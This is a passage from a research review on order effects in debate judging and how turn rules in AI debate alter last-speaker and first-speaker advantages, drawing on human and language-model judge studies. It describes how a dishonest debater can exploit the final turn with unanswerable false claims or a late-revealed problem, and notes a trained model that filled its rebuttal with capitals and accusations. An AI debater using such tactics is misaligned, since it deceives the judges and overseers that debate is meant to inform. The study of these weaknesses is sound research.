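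In the bridge debate, suppose the last speech reports that a sensor raised an alarm. The report need not change the opinion of a judge who already knows that this sensor often gives false alarms, but it is much harder to dismiss if the sensor has always been reliable. An experimenter could vary the sensor's record without making the speech longer or harder to understand. If the verdict then moved from recency to primacy, complexity alone couldn't explain the change. The adding form couldn't explain it either, because it gives the alarm the same strength whatever the judge already knows.

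### Does rereading remove the memory load?

Judges who have a transcript need to remember less, since they can look up the opening speech if they have forgotten it. They can also check whether a debater really made a claim they remember hearing, which would help with the memory errors that Hastie describes.

Having the evidence available doesn't guarantee that people will use it, though. In the bead experiments by Ashinoff and colleagues, recency appeared even though all the earlier beads stayed on the screen. Reviewing the evidence deliberately may work better. In *Eliminating recency with self‐review* (Ashton and Kennedy, 2002), auditors judging whether a company could stay in business showed recency, but a simple self-review technique eliminated it. Auditors who used it were also less likely to choose an audit report that contradicted their own judgment.

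Not every structured method has such support. Whitesmith's book tests the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with several explanations. British and American intelligence services teach the method, but it has not been proven to reduce cognitive bias.

The order in which judges reread the speeches could also matter. In the earlier example of two speeches of strength 0.3, the belief in the second speaker's answer ended at 0.545. Suppose the judge then rereads both speeches and reacts to them as if they were new. If the judge rereads the opening and then the reply, the belief rises to 0.567. If the judge rereads the reply and then the opening, it falls to 0.477 and the first speaker wins. A careful judge wouldn't count the same argument twice, but may still give extra weight to whatever they read last.

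The time between the debate and the verdict may also affect how much a transcript helps. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* summarises research that generally finds recency when people respond soon after the last item and primacy when they respond after a long delay. A judge who votes from memory the next day may therefore favour the first speaker, while one who rereads the debate just before voting may favour the second.

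A transcript also can't make technical material familiar or show how the arguments fit together. A judge who doesn't understand metal fatigue will have trouble weighing two pages about it, even with both open. Experience with the material may not prevent recency either. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) reports three experiments in which recency persisted despite practice, as it had in Zhang and colleagues' radar task. So a transcript probably weakens the reason to expect recency in long technical debates but doesn't remove it.

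### Questions of value and strategy

Some questions are complex even when every argument is short. Suppose the AIs debate whether a city should close its centre to cars. "Shops would lose customers" and "children could walk to school safely" are easy to understand and remember. But it is hard to decide how many lost customers would outweigh safer streets, and no measurement can settle that. By the model's definition, the task is complex because combining the arguments takes effort.

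Questions of strategy, such as whether a company should enter a new market, raise a similar problem. The outcome may eventually become known, but the judge can't check it during the debate and will never see what would have happened under the other choice. How much one argument matters also depends on other arguments. For example, a competitor's weakness matters only if the company can afford to exploit it.

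Engel and colleagues describe court cases similarly, because the evidence is often open to competing interpretations. They argue that scientists can apply Bayes' rule only after removing this ambiguity, and that courts can't remove it.

Hastie's research on punitive damages shows how people may approach such questions. Twenty college students decided whether a company had shown "reckless or callous disregard" for others and described their reasoning aloud. Fifteen relied mainly on a story of what had happened, three relied mainly on the legal criteria, and two fitted neither category. Nobody relied mainly on a list of arguments for and against. Only one student fully considered every legal criterion. Some participants in this research used their own standards, such as whether the company was greedy.

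The belief-adjustment model predicts recency for these questions even when the judge gives only one verdict. This prediction is less certain than the one for technical speeches, because short arguments are easy to hold in memory and a judge can interpret them to fit an early opinion. Debaters may also argue over which standard the judge should apply. If the first speaker persuades the judge that the car debate is about children's safety, the second speaker's evidence about shops may have little effect, even if the judge reads it last.

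## When the final rebuttal is an advantage, and how turn rules change it

A debater can gain from speaking last in three ways. The judge may give the closing speech too much weight because it is the most recent. The closing speaker can make a false or misleading claim that the opponent has no turn left to answer. The closing speaker also has one more chance than the opponent to rebut an argument the judge has already heard, and a rebuttal can lower that argument's value.

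Suppose a debater uses the last speech in a debate about a bridge to claim that the inspectors worked in thick fog and couldn't have seen any cracks. If there was fog, a good judge should give the inspection report less weight. If the day was clear, the opponent has no turn left to produce the weather record. Either way, the judge may react more strongly to the claim than if it had come halfway through the debate.

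Debate depends on sound rebuttals like the one about real fog, so a rule that removes the last speaker's advantage may also remove some of the benefit of debating.

### Why the model covers only recency

In the adding form of the belief-adjustment model, a rebuttal has the same strength whether it comes before or after the argument it answers. Suppose an opening speech of strength 0.3 relies entirely on the inspection report and raises the belief that the bridge is safe from 0.5 to 0.65. The reply proves that fog made the report worthless, so a sensible judge returns to 0.5. In the model, a reply that causes this drop has a strength of 0.23.

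If the judge hears about the fog first, the belief should stay at 0.5, because fog on the day of the inspection is not evidence about the bridge. The report should then leave the belief unchanged. But the model applies the fog's strength of 0.23 immediately, which lowers the belief to 0.38, and the report then raises it to 0.57. The model therefore predicts an order effect of seven points, although a sensible judge would show none.

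Earlier evidence can also change how people evaluate later evidence. Charman and colleagues (2015), as described by Wojciechowski and colleagues, found that DNA evidence of guilt had more influence than DNA evidence of innocence on how people evaluated a later alibi. A strong opening may likewise weaken a final rebuttal before the judge reads it.

### Feature debate

The toy debate by Kovařík and Carey shows how large a last-word advantage can be when the judge has no recency at all. They call it feature debate, and it works like this:

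1. The world is a list of features, each with a value from 0 to 1. Both debaters know every value, while the judge knows only how likely the different values are.
2. The question asks for a number *f* between 0 and 1 that depends on the features, such as the probability that a claim is true.
3. The debaters choose their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time.
4. A random draw decides who argues first. The debaters then take turns revealing the true value of one feature, until each has revealed N.
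5. The judge calculates the expected value of *f* from the revealed features. Each debater's reward is the distance between this value and the opponent's answer, minus the distance between this value and its own.

The judge updates correctly on every revealed feature but doesn't consider why the debater chose to reveal it. The debaters don't lie, because the judge can check one feature and the opponent would point out which one to check. This reasoning is weakest for the last turn, because the opponent has no turn left to point out a lie.

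Suppose two switches control a lamp, which is on when exactly one of them is up. The judge knows that each switch is up one time in ten. In fact both are up, so the lamp is off and the correct answer to "How likely is it that the lamp is on?" is 0. Each debater may reveal one fact, either the position of a switch or something irrelevant, such as the colour of the lampshade.

Before any switch is revealed, the judge believes with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 that the lamp is on. The judge raises this to 0.9 after learning that one switch is up, because the other is probably down, and then lowers it to 0 after learning that both are up.

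Suppose one debater has given a high answer and the other a low one. If the debater with the low answer speaks last, the belief ends at 0.18. The debater with the high answer gains nothing by revealing a switch, because its opponent would then reveal the other switch and take the belief to 0, so both talk about the lampshade. If the debater with the high answer speaks last, it reveals a switch unless its opponent already has, in which case it describes the lampshade. Either way, the belief ends at 0.9.

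Kovařík and Carey define these two outcomes for any feature debate with perfect play. Let L be the judge's final belief when the first speaker tries to raise it and the second tries to lower it, and let H be the final belief when they have the opposite aims:

L = max over i₁, min over i₂, …, max over i₂ₙ₋₁, min over i₂ₙ of the judge's final belief

H = min over i₁, max over i₂, …, min over i₂ₙ₋₁, max over i₂ₙ of the judge's final belief

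Here i₁ is the first feature revealed, i₂ is the second, and so on, and *n* stands for N. L is never larger than H, because moving second never hurts a debater. In the lamp debate, L is 0.18 and H is 0.9.

With a random speaking order, the best answers are exactly those between L and H. By Corollary 11, if both answers lie in this range, the debater who argues second has an expected utility, or average reward, of |a₁ − a₂|. For example, if the second speaker gave the higher answer, the belief ends at H, so the second speaker's reward is (H − a₁) − (H − a₂) = a₂ − a₁. In the lamp debate, if the answers are 0.18 and 0.9, whoever speaks last gains 0.72 and the other debater loses 0.72.

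The correct answer, 0, lies outside the range, so perfect debaters facing an unbiased judge would not give it. Against an opponent who answers 0.9, a debater who answers 0 gains 0.54 when it speaks last and loses 0.9 when it speaks first, an average loss of 0.18.

### From the last mover's advantage to the debate's error

The width of the range, δ = H − L, also limits how accurate the debate can be. Any answer between L and H is optimal, so the winning answer could lie at either end. The worst possible error is the distance from the correct answer to the farther end. This is at least δ/2, and it equals δ/2 only when the correct answer is the midpoint, (L + H)/2. In the lamp debate δ is 0.72, so the worst possible error must be at least 0.36, and it is actually 0.9.

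This link motivates Kovařík and Carey's test of reversing the speaking order. A simpler version of the bound applies to real debates, however well or badly the debaters argue. If a judge ends at 0.8 in one order and 0.4 in the other, at least one of these beliefs is 0.2 or more from the right probability.

A debate can be inaccurate even when the speaking order makes little difference. Suppose the lamp is on only when both switches are up, so the correct answer is now 1. The debater who wants a high belief can reveal one switch, which raises the judge's belief from 0.01 to 0.1, and the other debater describes the lampshade. The belief ends at 0.1 in either order, so speaking last brings no advantage, but the judge is wrong by 0.9. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs more arguments than the other.

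If extra turns let each debater reveal two facts, the one who benefits from the truth can reveal both switches without help, and speaking order no longer matters for either lamp. In general, feature debate finds the truth when each debater has enough turns to reveal every feature the answer depends on.

The test also doesn't distinguish recency from correct updating. If each switch is up only one time in a hundred, L falls to 0.02 and H rises to 0.99, so the judge nearly always ends up agreeing strongly with the last speaker. With many switches, the judge's belief can swing between sides after every turn. An experimenter who saw only the judge's ratings would probably suspect extreme recency, even though the judge updates correctly on each fact.

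Unanswered claims can mislead the judge even when they are true. In another of Kovařík and Carey's examples, one feature reveals an unlikely problem and another reveals an equally unlikely fix. If the dishonest debater reveals the problem early, the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. If the dishonest debater reveals the problem in the last turn, the judge never hears about the fix.

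### Discrediting one argument can damage others

A final rebuttal may also weaken opposing arguments that it doesn't address. As Wojciechowski and colleagues describe *The impact of discredited evidence* (Lagnado and Harvey, 2008), mock jurors read simplified criminal cases and judged the probability of guilt as evidence arrived. When they learned that a later item was unreliable, they also lost confidence in the first item, whether or not the two were related. Lagnado and Harvey call this an extension effect.

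Suppose a fingerprint and a witness independently triple the odds of guilt. A Bayesian who starts at even odds reaches 9:1, or 90%. If the witness turns out to have been in another city, the odds should return to 3:1, or 75%. A juror who shows the extension effect drops below 75%, as if discrediting the witness also weakened the fingerprint evidence.

The size of the effect depended on how close together in time the original and discrediting evidence appeared, and on whether the items pointed the same way, for example all towards guilt. The jurors apparently grouped evidence by the side it supported, even when the items had no causal connection.

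A debate speech usually contains several arguments for the same side, so a judge may group them in the same way. If an honest debater adds a weak argument to two good ones, the last speaker can easily attack the weak one, and the judge could then trust the good ones less too. The honest debater can respond to an earlier attack by pointing out that its other arguments still stand, but it can't respond to one made in the last turn.

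A judge can reasonably let a rebuttal of one piece of evidence weaken another. If the same officer collected the fingerprint and interviewed the witness, a mistake about one is a reason to doubt the other. A judge who catches a debater inventing a quotation should also trust that debater's other quotations less. The extension effect is a bias only when the judge gives less weight to evidence that doesn't depend on what the rebuttal discredited.

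### When a weak final rebuttal backfires

The last word can also hurt the debater who has it. McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) ran four experiments in which people heard both sides of a dispute. A weak second case often increased people's confidence in the first side, even though people considered that case weakly favourable to its own side when they judged it separately. This was more likely when the first case was stronger.

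In the estimation form of the belief-adjustment model, where the reference point is the current belief, a weak argument can also backfire, but for the debater who is ahead. Suppose belief in the opener's answer has already fallen to 0.3, and the last speaker adds an argument that on its own would suggest 0.4. This argument supports the last speaker's side, since 0.4 is below 0.5, but averaging it with the current belief raises belief in the opener's answer above 0.3. In the experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, by contrast, a weak case was most likely to backfire after a strong opposing one, when its speaker was probably behind.

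McKenzie and colleagues therefore propose a different reference point, a minimum strength that a case must reach before people count it as support. They suggest this minimum is fairly high because people expect each side to present a biased summary in its own favour. The minimum can vary with the circumstances. Suppose a strong opening leads the judge to expect a reply with a strength of at least 0.4. A reply of 0.3 falls short by 0.1 and counts in the opener's favour. If a weaker opening sets the minimum at 0.2, the same reply helps the debater who gives it. When people could tell that a weak case was unbiased, it moved their confidence in the intended direction.

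Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, tested the role of these expectations with a game. Two contestants could see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant wanted to convince the judge that the sticks averaged more than five inches, and the other wanted to convince the judge that they averaged less. Each could reveal one stick. Before acting as judges, the 723 participants said which stick from an example set they thought each contestant would show.

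About two thirds of participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", they moved against that contestant. Their average rating was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other participants stayed neutral, with an average of 50.1.

The reaction against weak evidence makes sense if the contestant chooses the best stick. If the longest stick is six inches, the other four are shorter, and the expected average is four inches if all lengths were equally likely beforehand. Hahn explains "damned by faint praise", where mildly positive information lowers a person's opinion, in a similar way. A reference that praises only a job applicant's punctuality suggests that the writer had nothing better to report. Hahn's version of Bayes' theorem assumes that a source would have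 mentioned stronger information if it existed, and it fitted experimental data well.

Strategic speakers may be only part of the explanation, though. Brown University (2011) reports experiments by Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman in which, even without an opposing advocate, people given weak evidence for a prediction considered it less likely than people given no evidence.

A final rebuttal is therefore most likely to backfire when the opponent's case is strong, the reply is weak and the judge expects the debater to use the best reply available. The risk is probably greatest when each side speaks only once. After several rounds, a judge may assume that the debater has already used its best arguments, so a minor point at the end is weaker evidence that it has no strong ones. But if the last speech has to answer one strong objection, the judge may still take a weak answer as a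 sign that no good one exists.

A rebuttal that backfires leaves its side worse off than saying nothing, but speaking last may still be better than speaking first. Wojciechowski and colleagues report that, in the work by McKenzie and colleagues, the average probability of guilt was 0.72 when a weak defence followed a strong prosecution and 0.75 in the opposite order. The defence did slightly better speaking last, although it might have done better still by saying nothing.

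### An early test with language-model judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether having the last word affects language-model judges. The debaters were two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the study used four models of varying ability as judges. Judge accuracy didn't differ significantly between alternating and simultaneous turns, and the researchers concluded that the second speaker's extra rebuttal was unimportant.

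But average accuracy is a poor measure of a last-word advantage. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time with simultaneous turns, and with alternating turns is right 80% of the time when the true side speaks last and 60% when it speaks first. If each side speaks last equally often, average accuracy is still 70%, even though speaking order changes accuracy by 20 points. To detect the advantage, an experimenter has to count how often the judge chooses the second speaker's answer.

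These judges may also have made little use of rebuttals. Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy, even though a single round of simultaneous speeches contains no rebuttals. If rebuttals hardly affect the verdict, an extra one can't give a debater much advantage.

The debaters had less reason to exploit the last turn than trained debaters would. Kenton and colleagues prompted them to debate but didn't train them to win, and the models' general training had rewarded honesty. The finding is therefore weak evidence about debaters that have learned which claims succeed when the opponent has no turn left to answer them.

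Kenton and colleagues also tested whether each question needs a debate in both orders by generating a second debate with the answers and the speaking order swapped. Using both orders had no significant effect on average accuracy and slightly reduced its variance. The judges' average choice between the first and second answer also stayed the same, with less variance. They concluded that assigning answer positions at random is enough.

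We would expect this if the judges consistently preferred one position. A judge who favours whichever answer comes first will do so in both debates, so combining them doesn't change how often the judge chooses "first". The preference helps the true answer in one debate and hurts it in the other. Randomly assigning positions gives the same average over many questions, but makes the result for each question depend more on luck.

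### What each turn rule changes

The table shows how six rules affect the judge's recency, the claims that nobody can answer and the extra chance to undermine earlier arguments.

| Turn rule | Recency | Unanswered claims | Extra chance to undermine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous turns | Remains for the speech the judge reads last | Both closing speeches go unanswered | Removed |
| Random speaking order | Evens out over many debates | Evens out over many debates | Evens out over many debates |
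| One simultaneous transcript read in both orders, with the judge's beliefs averaged | Largely cancels | Both closing speeches go unanswered | Already removed by simultaneous turns |
| New debates in both orders, with the judge's beliefs averaged | Evens out for each question | Evens out, but still rewards the last speaker in each debate | Evens out for each question |
| No new evidence in the last turn | Remains | Reduced | Remains |
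| Closing reply for the opener | Favours the opener | Favours the opener | Evens out |

**Simultaneous turns** remove the second speaker's extra chance to undermine the other side, but they leave the judge with two final speeches that nobody has rebutted instead of one. If the speeches have the same strengths as with alternating turns, the belief-adjustment model predicts the same recency effect, because its prediction then depends only on the order in which the judge receives them.

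**A random speaking order** prevents either debater from having a lasting advantage but doesn't make any single verdict more reliable. In the lamp debate, the random draw would decide who won. Kovařík and Carey don't consider the unfairness itself a serious concern, since a designer can randomise the order or use simultaneous turns.

Randomising the speaking order after the debaters have chosen their answers removes an incentive to give extreme answers, although it still doesn't reward the correct one. If the debaters know the order when they choose, the second speaker's best strategy is to toss a coin between L and H. In the lamp debate, it would answer 0.18 or 0.9 and gain 0.36 against a first speaker who chose the midpoint, 0.54.

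**Averaging both reading orders** works well against recency in the belief-adjustment model. For two speeches of fixed strengths *a* and *b* and a starting belief of 0.5, the final beliefs in the two orders add up to 1 + a − b. Their average is therefore

(1 + a − b)/2

The average belief across the two orders is above 0.5 whenever *a* is larger than *b*, so the stronger speech always wins. With strengths of 0.4 and 0.3, the two orders give beliefs of 0.61 and 0.49, which average 0.55. The experimenter has to average the beliefs rather than the verdicts, because in this example each speech would win one verdict and the better speech would only tie.

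This method works only with simultaneous turns. Kenton and colleagues ran new debates with the speakers swapped, which also works with alternating turns. Swapping treats the two sides equally, but debaters still have an incentive to save bold claims for the last turn.

**A ban on new evidence in the last turn** stops a debater from saving a surprise for the end, but it doesn't stop false rebuttals, such as a claim that there was fog on a clear day. It can also harm an honest last speaker, who may need a new fact to answer a misleading problem the opponent has just raised. A better version would allow new facts that directly answer the previous speech, but somebody has to decide which facts qualify. Kovařík and Carey note a similar difficulty with bans on repetition, since a program can block identical statements but a judge is needed to recognise rephrased ones.

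Checking the claims in the last speech deals with falsehoods more directly. In the tasks where only the debaters could read the source text, Kenton and colleagues provided a tool that checked whether a quoted passage appeared in it. An invented quotation in the last speech would therefore be caught, though the last speaker could still quote a real sentence misleadingly.

**A closing reply for the opener** lets the opener answer the second speaker's last speech but leaves the opener's own reply unanswered. Common law courts often use this order for closing arguments, with the side that has the burden of proof speaking first and last. In the belief-adjustment model, the reply needs very little strength to cancel the second speaker's recency advantage. If both main speeches have strength *a* and the judge starts at 0.5, a reply of strength

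c = a²/(1 + a²)

brings the belief back to 0.5. With a = 0.3, that is only 0.08. A full-length reply of strength 0.3 would overshoot and leave the opener's answer at 0.62. This argues for a much shorter closing reply, although a word limit controls length more reliably than strength.

Training can also make the closing reply a new weakness. For example, the model trained by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues learned to fill its closing rebuttal with capital letters and accusations.

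Another option is to end the debate early when the remaining turns can't change the result. Kovařík and Carey show how to do this for independent evidence when debaters reveal their strongest evidence first. Suppose a debater needs 3 more units of log-odds to win, has two turns left, and has just given an argument worth 1 unit. Its remaining arguments can't be stronger than that, so it can gain at most 2 units, and the debate can end. The rule is less safe with a judge who gives later evidence more weight, because debaters have a reason to save strong evidence for later.

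### How to separate the three advantages

An experimenter can measure recency alone by running simultaneous debates and showing each transcript in both orders, with the two speeches swapped within every round. A consistent preference for the speech read last must then come from the judge. The same language model can judge both versions in separate sessions, but each version would need a different human judge, since a person would remember the first version.

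The experimenter then runs alternating debates on the same questions with the same debaters, letting each side open once. The second speaker's advantage in these debates includes the effects of recency, of making claims the opponent can't answer, and of having an extra chance to undermine earlier arguments. Both parts of the test need answer labels that vary independently of speaking position.

Researchers who test both speaking orders should report how they made the swap, because not every method holds the arguments constant. Khan and colleagues kept the same debates and changed only how they presented them to the judge. Kenton and colleagues, who built on that study, say in a footnote that they generated new debates for the reverse order.

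Suppose the judge chooses the side read last in 54% of simultaneous debates and the second speaker in 62% of alternating ones. Recency then accounts for about four of the twelve percentage points above an even split, and the debaters' different opportunities to respond account for the other eight. Someone with access to the source material could divide those eight points by removing false and misleading claims from the closing speeches and showing the edited debates to new judges. If the second speaker's share fell to 57%, five of the eight points would come from claims that the opponent could have exposed. The other three would come mostly from sound rebuttals, which a designer would want to keep.

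Subtracting the percentages assumes that recency is equally strong in both formats. It could be stronger in alternating debates if a direct reply sharpens the contrast with the previous speech, and recency would then also account for some of the eight-point difference. Detecting a difference between 54% and 62% four times out of five would take roughly 600 independent debates in each format.

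## Order effects measured in AI debates

In the detective debates run by Liu and colleagues, 369 human judges each read one debate and gave a single verdict after all six speeches. They correctly identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side arguing for the truth spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The belief-adjustment model predicts the opposite order effect for complex material.

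Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether rhetorical tricks can sway judges. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a trick such as unnecessary jargon or extra supporting detail. The other four debates, one for each story, contained no tricks. The gap was wider in these four, at 75% against 32%, but only 72 people judged them.

Counting both correct and incorrect verdicts, the first speaker won 61% of the time, 11 points more than an even split. On the same scale, the tricks gave the side that used them an advantage of about nine points, so speaking first helped roughly as much as deliberate manipulation. Judges picked the culprit only 52% of the time overall. When judges are this uncertain, even a mild preference for one speaker can decide many verdicts.

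Judges also chose the side using a trick 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. The tricks appeared about equally often on both sides of every story, so this difference only reflects the first speaker's 58% win rate in these debates and is not independent evidence of an order effect. The first speaker won 71% of the debates without tricks, but the 72 judges in those debates read only four texts between them, so the higher figure may depend heavily on those particular texts.

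### Order or story?

Each story appeared in only one speaking order. The true side spoke first in the debates about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, and second in those about a missing briefcase and a stolen school trophy. Liu and colleagues argue that this balance lets them estimate the effect of speaking order without confounding. The balance does ensure that a judge who always picks the first speaker is right only half the time. But if the culprit was easier to identify in the quarterback and necklace debates, the same percentages could appear without any order effect.

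Recruiting more judges doesn't solve this problem, because the number of stories stays at four. If order has no effect and the stories differ in difficulty, there is a one-in-six chance that the two easiest stories are the ones where the true side opens. Liu and colleagues report a probability below one in a thousand that chance explains their result, but that calculation treats the judges as independent even though they shared the same four stories.

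The judges' explanations suggest that the true side may have done better when it opened because it had better evidence in those stories. The 56 judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the other judges, and 53 of the 56 had read the quarterback or necklace debate. In the necklace story, the culprit wore pointed heels that left marks in deep carpet, and 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence there chose correctly. The briefcase story offered little physical evidence, and its case against the guilty porter rested on his age, reserved manner and well-pressed uniform.

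Two other comparisons suggest that order mattered. The stories come from a website where readers of the full text vote on which suspects are guilty, and Liu and colleagues used those votes to choose the innocent suspect for each debate. Before showing the tricks to people, they had six language models judge all 68 debates to check whether the tricks worked.

| Story | Position of the true side | Readers of the full story | Human debate judges | Language-model judges |
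|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | First | 84% | 72% | 51% |
| Necklace | First | 53% | 66% | 34% |
| Briefcase | Second | 58% | 29% | 56% |
| Trophy | Second | 86% | 51% | 71% |

The figures for readers are the culprit's share of the guilty votes cast against the two suspects in the debate. The human judges' figures cover only the 242 people whose explanations Liu and colleagues analysed, and the language models' figures combine the six models' verdicts on all 17 debates about each story.

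Readers of the full stories gave the culprit an average of 72% of their votes in the briefcase and trophy cases, where the true side spoke second, and 68% in the quarterback and necklace cases, where it spoke first. The first two cases were therefore no harder for readers. Human debate judges matched the readers on average when the true side spoke first, but did about 30 percentage points worse than them when it spoke second. The language models showed the opposite pattern and were right 43% of the time when the true side spoke first and 63% when it spoke second. If better arguments for the true side in the quarterback and necklace debates explained the human results, the models should have done better on those debates too.

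These comparisons make a real preference for the first speaker more plausible, but they can't establish it. Readers saw every clue, while debate judges saw only what the two sides selected, and a language model may be persuaded by different arguments than a person. The first speaker was also always called Side A, so some judges may have preferred the letter A or the first option on the screen.

The debates that Liu and colleagues released would allow a much better test, because their speeches depended very little on one another, unlike what is usual in debates with alternating turns. The two accusations did not respond to each other. For the rebuttals, each debater's prompt contained a fixed summary of the opposing accusation and an instruction to ignore the opponent's actual wording, so the last speech answered the opposing accusation and not the rebuttal just before it. An experimenter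 could therefore swap the two speeches in each round, change the labels and show every story in both orders with almost no rewriting. About 100 judges for each order would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point change in one side's share of the verdicts.

Writing the speeches this way also removed most of the second speaker's usual advantages. The second speaker still had the last word, but it could not adapt its case to what the opponent had just said. If speaking order did cause the difference, it probably did so by affecting how judges read the debate rather than by allowing a better opening strategy.

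### Whether the opening speech became an anchor

The first round could have given the opening speaker an unusual advantage. The judges had not read the story, so they learned what had happened, who was involved and the circumstances from the first speech. The prompt instructed debaters not to accuse anyone yet, but it gave them facts that incriminated their own suspect and cleared the other. The second speaker then retold the same events with a different selection of facts.

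As in the bridge debate, the winner can then depend on how the judge processes equally persuasive speeches. A judge who anchors on the first speech and adjusts once at the end can favour the first speaker, even though the second speaker gives three of the five remaining speeches. A judge who updates after every speech will favour the second speaker.

The model predicts a single adjustment only when the items are simple, and it isn't clear that these debates were complex. A timer limited judges to 600 words a minute, and the minimum reading time for a whole debate was 61 to 83 seconds, which implies a length of roughly 600 to 830 words. The debates used everyday language except where jargon was the trick, and judges could reopen earlier speeches. But judges also had to keep track of unfamiliar people and reconcile two versions of the same events.

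The result contradicts the model if the debates count as complex, but agrees with it if they count as simple. Nobody measured their complexity beforehand, so the result isn't a strong test of the model.

The story model also fits, because the first speaker gave judges their first usable story. An experimenter could test this by giving half the judges a neutral summary of the case before the debate. If the first speaker gains from being the first to explain what happened, its advantage should be smaller among judges who read the summary.

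In one trick, called anchoring, the debater chose a fact from its opening and kept returning to it, asking whether the opponent's evidence outweighed it. This moved verdicts towards that side by an estimated 9.2 points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 20.4. The longer speeches had an estimated effect of 11.1 points, so there is no sign that repeating an opening fact works better than saying more. The trick left the opening speeches unchanged, so it can't show how much of the first speaker's success came from them.

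### Models that favoured the closing side

The six language models chose the second speaker in 60% of their verdicts on the detective debates. Older models had shown a similar preference. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to pick the winners of written debates between people on debate.org. One person argued for a proposition (Pro) and another against it (Con) over three to five rounds, and an audience voted.

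The test used a balanced set of 1,300 debates. Pro and Con each opened half of them, and the closing side had won the audience vote in half. GPT-3.5 nevertheless gave the closing side between 63% and 67% of its verdicts, depending on how the prompt labelled the two sides. GPT-4 also tended to favour the closing side.

Comparing GPT-3.5 with human voters gives better evidence of recency than counting wins for the last speaker. The closing side had an extra chance to reply, which may have improved its case, but the voters had read that reply too. GPT-3.5 still favored the closing side more than the voters did for the same speeches, so if the voters already overvalued the last speech, GPT-3.5 overvalued it even more.

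The voters may well have favored the side that spoke last, which won the audience vote in 67.5% of about 6,000 debates from the site. This suggests a recency effect in people, unlike the detective study. But Con usually spoke last, so audiences could have preferred Con for other reasons. For example, people who accept a challenge may pick propositions that are easy to attack.

A preference for the closing side can also make a model look like a better judge than it is. GPT-4 agreed with the audience on 86% of debates in a sample that kept the site's original mix, compared with 77% and 79% for two of the researchers, who judged 75 debates. The closing side usually won in that mix, so a model that favoured it would have agreed with the audience more often without understanding the arguments any better.

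Liu, Liu and He separately tested two other preferences and found that GPT-3.5 favoured the side named second in the instructions, as well as the label B over A and −1 over 1. When Pro was labelled 1 and Con −1, the model chose Con in 89% of the debates in which Con spoke last and 63% of those in which Pro spoke last. An experimenter looking only at the debates in which Pro spoke last would have concluded that the model favoured the first speaker.

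### What "position" means in simultaneous debates

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also reported a positional bias, but it was unrelated to who spoke last because the debaters wrote each round simultaneously. The researchers showed every debate to the language-model judge twice, swapping which answer was labelled A and which B, as well as the order of the debaters in the transcript. The verdict sometimes changed although the arguments were the same. Since the labels and the order changed together, the test doesn't show which of them the judge responded to.

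Weaker judges had a stronger positional bias. GPT-3.5-Turbo was more sensitive to the swap than GPT-4-Turbo, and GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, always predicted answer A. Human judges who read the debates were about as biased as GPT-4-Turbo.

Khan and colleagues measured GPT-4-Turbo's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to A and B. Its average confidence was lower when the swap reversed its decision, but in a quarter of cases it reversed its decision and remained more than 98% confident. Discarding a judge's low-confidence verdicts therefore can't remove the effects of order and labels.

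Khan and colleagues also varied the length of the debates from one to six rounds. The language-model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate in longer debates, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly worse after two rounds. Khan and colleagues suggest that the false side became more persuasive as the debate went on, partly because the true side often chose poor quotations.

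A growing positional bias could produce the same decline. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time in both versions of a short debate. In a long debate, it is right 80% of the time when the true answer is in its preferred position and 40% when it is not, so its average falls to 60%. Judging both versions prevents the bias from favouring one answer, but the bias still makes the judge less accurate. A researcher would need to count how often swapping the positions reverses the verdict at each length to tell the two explanations apart.

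### Moving one finding through a list

More recent models show smaller order effects when the evidence is not a debate. In the biology experiment by Igoe and colleagues, one of ten findings strongly supported the hypothesis and the other nine were neutral. The experiment varied the strong finding's position in the list. The table converts the results into the change in a 50% belief when the strong finding came first instead of later.

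| Model | Change when the strong finding came first |
|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +5.8 points |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | +4.0 points |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +1.2 points |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | +1.0 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | −1.6 points |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −1.6 points |

A positive number means primacy. The figure for GPT-5.6-sol is too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. The clear effects are small compared with the 9 to 15 points of recency among Trueblood and Busemeyer's mock jurors. The classifier, which has the largest effect, outputs a number directly instead of writing its answer in words.

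For these judges, the results rule out the averaging form of the belief-adjustment model, in which each neutral finding pulls the belief back towards the middle. If every new item received 30% of the weight, a strong finding in first place would keep only 4% of its original effect after nine neutral ones, compared with an average of 49% in the later positions tested. The judges showed nothing close to this difference, unless the strong finding had almost no effect to begin with. The results are closer to the adding form, in which neutral items change nothing and the position of the strong finding shouldn't matter. Falling sensitivity to new findings could explain the small primacy effects.

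Neutral padding can't reveal the contrast effect, because that effect requires opposing evidence. Igoe and colleagues paired equally strong findings for and against a hypothesis and showed each pair in both orders. They averaged the two orders to test whether the pair's joint effect equalled the sum of the separate effects. The difference between the two orders would be more useful to a debate researcher, because it is the closest match to the ab rule for two opposing speeches. Igoe and colleagues have released their models' individual predictions, so it may be possible to calculate this difference.

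When Qwen3 and Ibis0 reasoned in writing before answering, each shifted away from primacy by nearly three points from an even belief. This almost removed Qwen3's primacy and turned Ibis0's into slight recency. The same judge can therefore favour different speakers depending on whether it reasons first. The result for Qwen3 is less certain. Because Ibis0 is a further-trained Qwen3, other model families may not behave the same way.

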